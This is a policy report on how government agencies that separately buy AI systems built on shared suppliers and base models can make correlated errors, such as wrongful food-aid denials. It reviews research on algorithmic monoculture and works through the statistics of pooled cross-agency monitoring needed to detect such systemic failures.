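# Fragmented public AI deployments and the difficulty of detecting systemic failures

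## Public AI systems, their suppliers and the question of detection

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications for benefits, flag possible fraud, answer questions from the public and help staff with paperwork. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses listed by US federal agencies for 2025, and states and cities run their own systems. Each agency mostly chooses, buys and sets up its own software, but many buy from the same companies, and those companies often build on the same few AI models. A fault in a shared product or model can harm people in many places at once while each agency sees only its own cases.

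Suppose thirty state and county agencies use the same commercial product to help decide food aid claims. It reads pay slips and bank statements and recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker. The supplier then replaces the product's language model with a newer version. The new model handles most documents better, but it tends to read a one-off payment, such as back pay, as regular monthly income, which makes some eligible families appear to be over the income limit. Each agency decides 1,000 claims a month. Each refused about 40 eligible families a month before the update and refuses 50 now. If one in ten of those families appeals and wins, the number of appeals each agency loses rises from about four a month to about five.

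No manager would suspect the model because of one extra lost appeal. Numbers that small vary from month to month anyway, and a manager could easily attribute the increase to new caseworkers, a rule change or a legal aid clinic taking more cases. Across all thirty agencies, 300 more families a month lose their food aid because of the update, and lost appeals rise from about 120 to about 150. That total would be good reason to investigate, but nobody has the combined figures for all the agencies.

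The example uses invented figures but is based on real circumstances. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Nevada has spent about $1 million on SAS software that scores food-aid cases by their risk of error, and that West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology. Michigan uses a different tool, and its officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. The main federal error rate for food aid would not help much either, because it covers overpayments and underpayments, while the government measures wrongful denials separately. Under a 2025 law, most states with a main error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits, so states have a strong reason to watch that rate, even though it leaves out the families in the example.

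Some of the usual advice would also miss this fault. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, who heads the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying AI in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. This should catch a badly broken system, but probably not an update that arrives long after the trial has ended and raises the refusal rate by one percentage point.

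### Who decides

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets AI policy for the US federal government, and each agency carries it out. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires every agency to have a chief AI officer and to test and monitor its own "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effect. OMB presumes that AI that decides eligibility for benefits is high-impact. It collects the use case inventories, the public lists of AI uses that most agencies must compile each year. It also chairs a council of the chief AI officers, but it does not choose the agencies' AI systems or check their output.

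*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes how differently agencies have filled in the details. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for deciding which systems are high-risk, while the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a much smaller body, was still working out its procedure. Langevin accepts that agencies face different risks and need room to judge them, but objects to each one inventing its own process for doing so. This distinction matters for detection because two agencies can set different limits on acceptable error and still compare their results, provided they count errors in the same way.

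Bureaus within the same agency can also adopt AI separately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government* examined the 240 AI systems that the Justice Department had reported by the end of 2024. Fewer than 5% served the whole department, almost 70% belonged to a single bureau, and twelve of the 240 were licence-plate readers.

OMB's policy covers federal agencies, but states run Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities) and food aid day to day, and they buy the software for it themselves. Blodnieks's *Medicaid Eligibility System Vendor Map* shows that most state Medicaid agencies get their eligibility software from private companies. The contracts are so hard to find that the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, has had to file public records requests for some of them. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's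 Disabled*, from KFF Health News, found that at least 25 states had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run systems that control access to benefits. Those states had 53 million people on Medicaid in April 2023, according to an earlier investigation in The Texas Tribune.

### What an agency's system consists of

A public AI system can be thought of as four layers. The bottom layer is a base model, a general-purpose AI model that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. A company builds a product around it, with its own instructions, rules and screens. The agency then connects the product to local data, such as wage records, and adjusts the settings to fit local law. At the top, staff read the output and act on it or overrule it.

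Cybersecurity staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used a product from the company Andesite AI to review possible security incidents, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which drew on the department's 2025 inventory. The product ran on Claude Sonnet, a model developed by Anthropic, which it reached through Amazon's cloud service. The department is the *deployer*, the agency that uses the system, and Andesite, Amazon and Anthropic are *suppliers*, the companies that make or sell it. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details of development, although most entries gave no such details.

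How far a fault spreads depends on the layer it starts in. If a caseworker misunderstands a screen, the damage stays in one office. If an agency enters last year's income limit, the error affects that agency's applicants. A bad product release can reach every customer. A change in the base model can reach customers of several competing products, who do not know that they rely on the same model.

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between the company and the Defense Department. Agencies then had to work out which of their systems used it, as anyone would have to do after discovering a fault in a widely used model. FedScoop reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. It called this "almost certainly an undercount", since an agency may list the cloud provider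 or the product and leave out the model. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. A court paused the order on March 26, and the GSA, which does much of the government's purchasing, restored the tools (GSA, 2026).

### Terms for shared failure

A *systemic failure*, such as the food-aid update, affects many agencies' systems at once. A wrong income limit in a single county is not systemic, however many people it hurts.

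Errors are *correlated* when different systems get the same cases wrong more often than they would by chance. If two screening tools each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, about 1% of applicants will be misjudged by both (0.1 × 0.1). If 6% are misjudged by both, the errors are correlated, and the second tool will probably also refuse an applicant whom the first wrongly refused.

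A *common-cause failure* is a set of errors at several agencies that share a single source. That source may be a model update, but it can also be something other than a model. If a commercial wage database lists people in jobs they have left, every agency that checks income against it will overstate some applicants' earnings, whatever software it runs. Errors can also be correlated without a single source. Two developers who train their models separately can still end up with similar blind spots, with no shared update to reverse.

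The thirty agencies serve different people, so their systems rarely judge the same case. But the systems tend to make the same errors, so if one wrongly refuses a family, the other twenty-nine probably would too. One way to check this is to give every system the same test file and compare the answers.

*Pooled monitoring* means combining records or results from many agencies to find failures. The agencies can put their records in one database, or each can keep its own and answer the same query. In the food-aid example, each of the thirty agencies could report every month how many claims it decided and how many refusals it reversed on appeal.

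The second number is the *denominator*, the total number of decisions or cases, which is needed to turn a count of errors into a rate. If one agency decides 10,000 claims a month and reverses 20 refusals, its reversal rate is 0.2%. An agency that decides 1,000 claims a month and reverses five refusals has a higher rate, 0.5%, despite making fewer reversals.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

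People who worry about fragmented public AI may mean that failures are shared, that nobody could detect them, or that nobody is required to look for them. Each claim needs its own evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agree even when both are wrong, and that they agree more when they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested for *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get the same, often bad, result from every system they meet. Sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how the developer adapted the model to each task. These findings come from benchmarks and datasets. They make shared failure in government plausible but do not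 show how common it is.

A Deloitte spokesperson told KFF Health News that the states own their eligibility systems, which are "built to their unique specifications". If so, two states that use Deloitte might have little code in common, and a shared supplier need not mean shared faults. Yet the reporters found that disabled people in both Michigan and Texas ended up in limited programmes for reproductive and sexual health when they qualified for full Medicaid. Deloitte said it had found no anomalies that cause routine denials for disabled people, and Michigan said it knew of no systemic problem. The similarity between the states is a good reason to look for a common cause but doesn't establish one, and outsiders who cannot compare the systems will struggle to determine whether one exists.

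Detecting such failures is difficult mostly because knowledge is scattered. In the food-aid example, the supplier knows when it changed the model and which agencies received the change, but not which refusals were wrong. The agency knows which appeals it lost, but may never have heard of the update. The family knows that the back pay was a one-off, but cannot tell that hundreds of others have the same complaint. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern more generally in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on workshops and published research for the US standards agency NIST. They report that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring, and that arrangements for sharing it are immature.

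The problem extends beyond the United States. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists reasons agencies in many countries struggle to share data with each other: rules that forbid it or that staff find unclear, approvals that take months, and formats that do not match. It also cites a British parliamentary committee, which found in 2025 that the government had "no systematic mechanism" for bringing together what it learned from AI pilots.

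An agency can struggle to understand even its own system. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home-care hours, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

Sending two numbers a month takes no new technology, so the third question, whether anyone is obliged to look, may matter as much as the second. OMB requires federal agencies to design their monitoring of high-impact AI to detect changes to a system after deployment. An agency that cannot access the model or the code may test the system before deployment by querying it and observing the outputs. But each agency has to monitor only its own uses. The tasks OMB gives the council of chief AI officers include coordination and shared templates, but not comparing errors across agencies. The policy also excludes software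 that follows only human-written rules, so some automated eligibility systems would fall outside it even if a federal agency ran them. Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" among the open questions.

Thirty agencies using thirty unrelated AI systems would share fewer failures, and any single fault would hurt fewer people. This is a valid argument for letting agencies choose their own systems. However, when agencies buy separately but depend on the same underlying model or dataset, they lose much of that protection and still have no common view of the results.

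### Why compare with health records

One remedy is to make agencies adopt common standards so that their records can be combined. The United States has tried this on a large scale with health IT, and enough time has passed to judge the results. Under a 2009 law, the federal government began paying thousands of separate hospitals and medical practices in 2011 to adopt electronic health record (EHR) software that met federal standards. It later penalised many of those that had not done so. The programme was partly meant to achieve *interoperability*, the ability of different organisations' systems to exchange data and use what they receive, and one hope was that public health agencies would see outbreaks sooner. Hospitals, like benefits agencies, bought separately, often from the same few suppliers, and set up the same product in different ways.

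The comparison with disease surveillance is weakest in what the records contain. A positive measles test means much the same thing in every hospital, and laboratories produce it as part of their ordinary work. But a wrongly refused claim looks like a correctly refused one in the records until somebody appeals or reviews the file, and putting thirty agencies' records into the same format would not change that.

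## How separate agencies come to make the same errors

Thirty agencies can sign separate contracts and still wrongly refuse the same kinds of families. Whether this happens depends on which parts of their systems they share and how much each agency customizes its own system during setup.

Computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which lets one disease ruin a whole region's harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. In the paper's model, two employers take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that a supplier offers to both. If both use the supplier's ranking, the employer that hires second takes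 the next name on the same list and loses its own staff's independent opinion. Under fairly general assumptions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each employer does best to use the supplier's ranking, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

Benefits agencies do not compete for claimants, so this result does not apply to them directly. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. But agencies have a similar incentive, because each can sensibly pick the most accurate product available without considering how many others have picked it.

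Bommasani's *Picking on the Same Person* shifted attention from the organisations to the people they turn away. It proposed the *component-sharing hypothesis*, that systems that share parts, such as training data or a base model, will more often fail the same people.

### The same product

In the food-aid example, each of the thirty agencies would have its own income limits and local records, but all would use the same model to read pay slips.

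The best evidence on how much customers' choices change a shared product comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used software from pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model then determined whether they were recommended. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

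Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent decisions at that rate would have left only about 3% without one. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with less than 0.1% if the decisions had been independent. Some employers used the same model, but few applicants encountered the same model at two employers, so most of the excess must have come from models that pymetrics had trained separately.

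The employers' choices still mattered. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. Individual models could also have their own faults. In about 11% of the positions the researchers could test, the model recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. This disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions.

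Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company turned down matched the share expected by chance, which suggests that the excess at pymetrics came from centralised screening. However, the résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little to agree about and weakens the comparison. Real applicants vary in ability, and Bommasani's team had no independent measure of it, so some of the people whom every model turned down may have been poor candidates for all of those jobs.

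### The same base model in different products

When two suppliers build competing products on the same base model, each can retrain the whole model on its own examples, train a small added component without changing the original model, or just write instructions for it.

Bommasani's *Picking on the Same Person* compared two kinds of training, one that leaves the base model unchanged and one that retrains it. The researchers adapted a language model to four text-sorting tasks and an image model to spotting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They measured outcome homogenization as the rate at which every system failed the same person or group, divided by the rate expected by chance, so a value of 1 means no excess. Leaving the base model unchanged produced more homogenization than retraining it, but the amount of retraining did not reliably predict how much. One method left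 more than 99.9% of the language model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) unchanged, yet homogenization was about as low as with full retraining.

Surprisingly, the most homogeneous failures in the image test came from models that the researchers trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs, with no shared base model. The researchers suspect that these models all learned the quirks of one narrow dataset, while the base model's much broader training partly protected the models built on it. If so, a shared base model can sometimes make errors less alike.

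A supplier that only writes instructions leaves the base model unchanged, and the evidence on how much instructions alter its output is mixed. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that rewording the prompt or changing how the model samples its words was not enough to restore the variety missing from its book reviews and code. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025), which ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, found that different prompts did produce some diversity in predictions, even from a single model. But even when rewording the instructions produces different answers, it does not guarantee better answers on the cases the base model handles badly, which is what an agency needs.

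### Shared data, labels and rules

Models can also resemble one another because they learned from the same records. In another experiment, Bommasani's *Picking on the Same Person* trained several models on US census data to predict people's employment, income and health insurance. In one version, the models for the different tasks all learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from a separate sample of the same population. Across this and other datasets, sharing records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so an agency that checked only accuracy would not notice the difference.

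The excess was also much smaller when the researchers compared racial groups instead of individuals, so a standard check for racial disparities could miss it. The effect did not appear in every case. The two versions also converged as the datasets grew, so the result is hard to extend to language models, which learn from very large collections of text. An agency can often add local examples to a product, but it usually cannot remove the data the developer has already used.

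Agencies can make the same errors even if each trains a model on only its own data, because they may share a flawed *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict. A label often stands in for something harder to measure. Each pymetrics client supplied its own employees as examples, but all the models learned to predict whether an applicant resembled current staff, which is not quite the same as whether the applicant would do the job well.

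The same thing could happen with fraud detection. Suppose ten agencies each train a tool on their own past investigations, with no supplier or data in common. All ten treat "investigators found a problem" as if it meant "fraud". If investigators everywhere tended to check self-employed claimants more than others, they will have found more problems in that group, and all ten tools will flag self-employed people too often. An agency can raise the threshold so that its tool flags fewer people, but the tool will still rank self-employed claimants too high.

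A misread rule can spread in much the same way, even in software that contains no AI. Suppose a federal rule requires agencies to ignore one-off payments when they calculate monthly income, and a supplier's programmers apply the exception only to tax refunds. Every agency that uses the software will then count back pay as income. Each state can enter its own income limit correctly and still calculate income incorrectly. If the federal guidance is ambiguous, another supplier could make the same mistake independently, so an agency that changed suppliers could still have the same problem.

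### How much the errors overlap

Before Kim and colleagues published *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, there was little large-scale evidence on whether different language models make different mistakes. They analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and compared the ratings with human scores for some of the pairs.

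Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, so chance agreement was about 13%, and the actual average was 42%.

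Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models still made more similar errors after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. An agency that picks a leading model from a different company may therefore get less variety than it expects. Buyers also cannot always see the similarities in advance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

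Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more plausible, just as two students can miss the same hard exam questions without copying from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. After accounting for both, the correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

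This does not settle the matter, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which made them look almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as other companies' models were added. The researchers could not tell whether the similarity among the Helm models was real. Among the Hugging Face models, they found clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects the models were good at, and concluded that some monoculture was present.

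The family loses its benefits whether the claim is hard for every system or several systems share a blind spot, but the agency's options differ. If the claim is hard for every system, perhaps because the pay slip is illegible, a different supplier will not help and there may be no faulty component to repair. If several systems share a blind spot, a system with a different origin might get the claim right.

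The 60% figure has no equivalent in decisions to approve or refuse, because these have only one wrong answer and two systems that both get it wrong must agree. The relevant measure for such decisions is how often the systems are wrong about the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) had already measured this for commercial services that recognised spoken commands, classified facial expressions or judged whether a text was positive or negative. It compared three services for each task, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using eleven datasets in total and results from 2020 to 2022.

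The baseline assumed that the services failed independently. On one set of spoken digits, the three services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%, so the baseline predicted that all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings. They all failed on 12.9%. On all eleven datasets, the services were all correct or all wrong more often than the baseline predicted.

Better models did little to fix the cases that all three services got wrong. When one service improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, in one set of reviews, Amazon's service corrected 78 cases that all three had got wrong, but its new errors turned 78 others into failures for all three.

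Toups and colleagues considered whether the services made the same errors because some images were difficult. People disagreed more about the facial expressions that every service misclassified, but every service also misclassified some images that people found clear. The researchers could not test whether shared data or components were responsible, because they knew too little about how the companies had built the services.

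In one comparison using 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than those of two dermatology models. Caseworkers who have the same training and read the same manual may also make the same mistakes, so an agency should compare its software's decisions with those its staff would have made, rather than assume that people err independently.

How often two systems misjudge the same claim depends on their accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are. Two systems that each misjudge 10% of claims independently will both misjudge about 1%. Two more accurate systems that each misjudge 2%, with half of those errors in common, will also both misjudge 1%, even though their errors are much more strongly correlated.

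In these tests, the researchers also gave every system the same inputs and treated its answer as final. In practice, agencies connect their systems to different records and receive different documents, and their staff may correct the output. These differences could reduce the overlap in errors, but shared data could increase it if the agencies all buy the same faulty wage records.

### Whether buying separately protects people

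A supporter of separate purchasing could accept all of this evidence and still argue that imperfect diversity is worth having. Suppose each of thirty agencies has a 5% chance of receiving a seriously faulty update in a given year. If they all use one product, there is a 5% chance that all thirty fail together, but with thirty unrelated products that chance is practically zero. In most years at least one agency will have a fault, but the others can keep working and perhaps lend it staff or a working system.

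In this example, an average of 1.5 agencies a year receive a faulty update whether or not their systems are diverse, so diversity does not reduce the average harm. It does prevent the worst outcome, in which no working system is left to switch to. It can also make a fault easier to notice, since agencies with working systems provide a comparison. When every system has the same fault, their results match. Gradient Institute (2026) warns, in the context of AI agents that check one another's work, that people can mistake this kind of agreement for reliability.

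Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the outcomes depend on how all of them interact. This is a real advantage if somebody examines the single algorithm using everyone's outcomes, but much less of one if thirty agencies each examine only their own small share of the outcomes.

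Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common claim that monoculture shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whatever software the employers use. But food aid has no fixed number of places, and an agency can approve every eligible family. They accept that when each decision-maker approves everyone above a fixed score, a person who applies to several is more likely to be approved by at least one if the decision-makers use different systems. A family seeking food aid, however, can usually apply to only one agency, so it gains nothing if software in a neighbouring state would have approved it.

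The case for diversity therefore depends on whether agencies that buy different systems get different errors. A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives a rough idea of how much the errors overlap. Twenty employers each interview their top-ranked quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If every employer used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If each employer chose at random, about 0.3% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%.

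Buying different models therefore removed most of the shared exclusion, but far more remained than if the models had made independent decisions. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% does not measure error. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* also found that the models rarely all excluded the same person but were still noticeably similar. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful, and argue that even a large choice of equally good models may not reduce homogenization.

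Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In a related simulation, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that employers hired the best-rated applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection. An agency that chose a weaker model just to be different would probably make more mistakes with its own claimants. Few managers could justify that to the people they serve as protection against a shared failure that might never happen.

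Buying AI systems separately prevents shared errors only if the systems differ in the part that contains the fault. If two agencies use different products built on the same base model, a bad release of one product won't affect the other agency, but a bad change to the base model could affect both. Using different base models would keep such a change from affecting both, but the agencies could still rely on the same faulty wage database or the same misreading of a rule.

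### How concentrated the suppliers are

Federal inventories give some idea of how often agencies rely on the same companies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found that Microsoft was the dominant supplier agencies listed. A version of its Copilot assistant supported 102 uses, and Anthropic's Claude appeared 25 times. These are small shares of the total, but a count of uses does not show how many people each use affects.

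Concentration can be much higher for a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that eight of the ten largest federal agencies were using hiring algorithms from one company, HireVue, in May 2023. Deloitte's contracts for state eligibility systems are another example.

According to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, agencies filled in the supplier field for only 115 of the 445 uses they classed as high-impact, and some of those entries were placeholders such as "Not available". Nobody can tell from this inventory how many high-impact systems share a supplier, let alone a base model.

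## What pooled data can detect that one agency cannot

Suppose three agencies serve the same million people. One decides food aid, another Medicaid and the third housing support, and each gets 5% of its decisions wrong. If the errors are independent, 125 people get a wrong decision from all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000,000). If the errors all fall on the same people, the number is 50,000. Each agency's error rate is 5% in both cases, so its managers couldn't tell from that rate alone which case they are in, even if they measured it perfectly.

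Most real cases lie somewhere in between. For two systems that each make errors on a share p of people, with a correlation of r between their errors, the chance that both fail the same person is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the excess. When r is 0 the errors are independent, and when it is 1 both systems fail exactly the same people. With p at 5% and r at 0.3, both systems fail 1.675% of people, or 16,750 in a million, compared with 2,500 by chance. An agency can estimate p from its own files, but r describes a pair of systems, so nobody can calculate it from one agency's records.

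Knowing r for every pair is not enough to calculate how many people all three agencies fail, so those people have to be counted. If r is 0.3 for each pair in this example, the number could be anything from zero to 16,750. The formula rearranges a definition of correlation used in *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, a study of corporate debt defaults by Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado. They compared several models of fifty Japanese companies, all with the same default rate and the same correlation between pairs. In one model, once three companies had defaulted, practically all the others did too. In the other models, the risk of further defaults rose much more slowly.

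An overlap above p² does not prove that the systems share a component, because hard cases can also produce such an overlap. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overlap among the commercial services only if about a quarter of the cases were around 3.5 times as hard as the average, which they considered extreme.

Agencies that serve different people can still measure how much their systems' failures overlap by running the same test cases through every system. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) did this with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from one specification. Each program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each had passed 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 48 on the same million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115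 expected if the programs had failed independently.

The average program failed on only 387 of the million inputs, so a 200-case acceptance test would usually find nothing wrong. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, much as separate suppliers might misread the same benefits rule. The experiment used no personal data, but it needed a trusted reference program to supply the right answers. For a similar test, benefits agencies would have to agree on the right decision for every test claim, and the test would miss any situation its designers had not thought of.

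### How long it takes to notice a small rise

A shared fault often first appears as a small increase in an error rate. Suppose staff at each of thirty agencies recheck 500 randomly chosen decisions a month, and a model update raises the share that are wrongful denials from 2.0% to 2.5%. How many decisions must they recheck to distinguish this rise from chance?

The answer depends on how much risk of a mistake they will accept. A common choice is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing the rise when it is real. For these values, the standard formula that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give for comparing two proportions becomes:

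n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of reviewed decisions needed in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after the update, and p̄ is their average, 2.25%. The two terms in the square brackets come to 0.411 and 0.177. The square of their sum is about 0.345, and dividing that by 0.005² (0.000025) gives about 13,800 decisions before the update and another 13,800 after it.

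One agency would need about 28 months to review that many decisions after the update, and the supplier might well have replaced the model again by then. Thirty agencies together review 15,000 a month, so they would need less than one month. The single agency would also need 28 months of comparable reviews from before the update.

Appeals reveal a problem much more slowly than reviews do. In the food-aid example at the start, lost appeals rose from about four to five per 1,000 claims. By the same formula, detecting that rise takes about 70,300 claims in each period, which one agency would need nearly six years to collect and all thirty agencies a little over two months. But the update also raised wrongful refusals from 4% to 5% of claims, and an agency that rechecked every claim would need only about 6,700 claims, which it would receive in less than seven months. More reviewing can therefore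 partly replace pooling, and a very large state might review enough decisions to do without it. Small agencies have fewer options. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* describes the same problem in hospitals, where those with few scans may have to check less often or accept less sensitive checks.

The size of the rise matters even more than the number of agencies. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample needed, so a large fault is easy to find. If the update raised wrongful denials from 2% to 10%, one agency would need only about 140 reviews after it to detect the rise, just over a week's work at 500 a month.

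### What a missing label costs

The example so far assumes that all thirty agencies have received the update. If only ten have, and the pooled records do not show which ten, the combined error rate rises from 2.0% to about 2.17%. This rise is a third as large, so detecting it takes more than eight times as many reviews, or about 7.7 months of pooled data. If each record is labeled with the model version, analysts can examine the ten agencies separately and detect the rise in about 2.8 months, using only a third of the data.

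| Agencies in the analysis | Error rate before and after | Reviews needed after the update | Reviews a month | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, which has the update | 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 500 | 28 |
| Thirty agencies, all with the update | 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 15,000 | 0.9 |
| Thirty agencies, ten with the update, no label | 2.0% to 2.17% | 115,300 | 15,000 | 7.7 |
| Only the ten agencies with the update, found by label | 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 5,000 | 2.8 |
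| Thirty agencies, one with a fault, no label | 2.0% to 2.02% | 11.1 million | 15,000 | 740 |

The last row shows why relying on a combined total is risky. A fault that one agency could find in 28 months would take about 62 years to find in the unlabelled pool.

Analysts can also use the label to see which agencies did not get the update. If wrongful denials rise at the ten agencies with the new model and stay flat at the other twenty, a recession or a new federal rule is unlikely to be the cause. The evidence that the update is responsible is stronger if the agencies installed it on different dates and wrongful denials rose at each agency after it did so.

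A supplier's name would not be enough to identify the underlying model, because products from different suppliers can share a base model and one supplier can run several versions at once. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a developer's name and a model's architecture are both weak guides to whether models fail independently, and that auditors should compare the models' behaviour directly. Agencies could check the supplier and model labels by running a shared test file through their systems and comparing the outputs.

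Combined totals can hide racial disparities like the one Bommasani and colleagues found in some pymetrics positions. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, yet about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the ratio was below four-fifths. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid almost all of this disparity.

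### When one agency is enough

A single agency can find a large fault that occurs every time, and it may not need statistics. If a new release rejects every pay slip from a particular employer, a caseworker could notice the pattern after looking at a few refusals, and single sites have found such faults. A fault present from the first day won't cause a rise in errors, but the agency can still find it by rechecking a random sample of files against the rules. The agency can also find its own local mistakes, such as an outdated income limit, faster than anyone could by analysing pooled data.

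Pooling data makes rare harms easier to detect. If a system makes a damaging mistake in one case out of 10,000, an agency has to examine about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one example. An agency that handles 1,000 claims a month would need two and a half years to do that, and staff could easily mistake a single example for a clerical error. Thirty agencies of that size could pool the same number of claims in a month.

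An agency that finds a fault cannot tell from its own records whether other agencies have it too, and the right response depends on the answer. If the fault is local, the agency can correct a setting and compensate its own claimants, but if it came with an update, the supplier has to fix it and every other customer needs to know. Without counts from the other agencies, nobody can tell whether ten families or 300 have lost food aid because of the update.

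### Why detection takes longer in practice

The formula assumes that measured error rates vary only by chance, depending on which files staff recheck. Real error rates also change when staff leave, offices fall behind or a plant closure brings a wave of unusual claims. If such events typically shift an agency's true error rate by half a percentage point from one year to the next, a half-point rise after an update is unremarkable, however many files the agency reviews. Pooling data from thirty agencies mostly cancels out these local shifts if they are unrelated, and the average moves by only about 0.09 points (0.5 ÷ √30). Adding agencies then helps more than adding reviews. Pooling does not cancel out shifts that affect all the agencies at once.

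Agencies also have different error rates, so the pooled rate can change when agencies join or leave. If ten agencies with a 4% error rate join twenty with a 1% rate, the combined rate doubles to 2% even though no agency has got worse. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each agency with its own past and then combining the changes.

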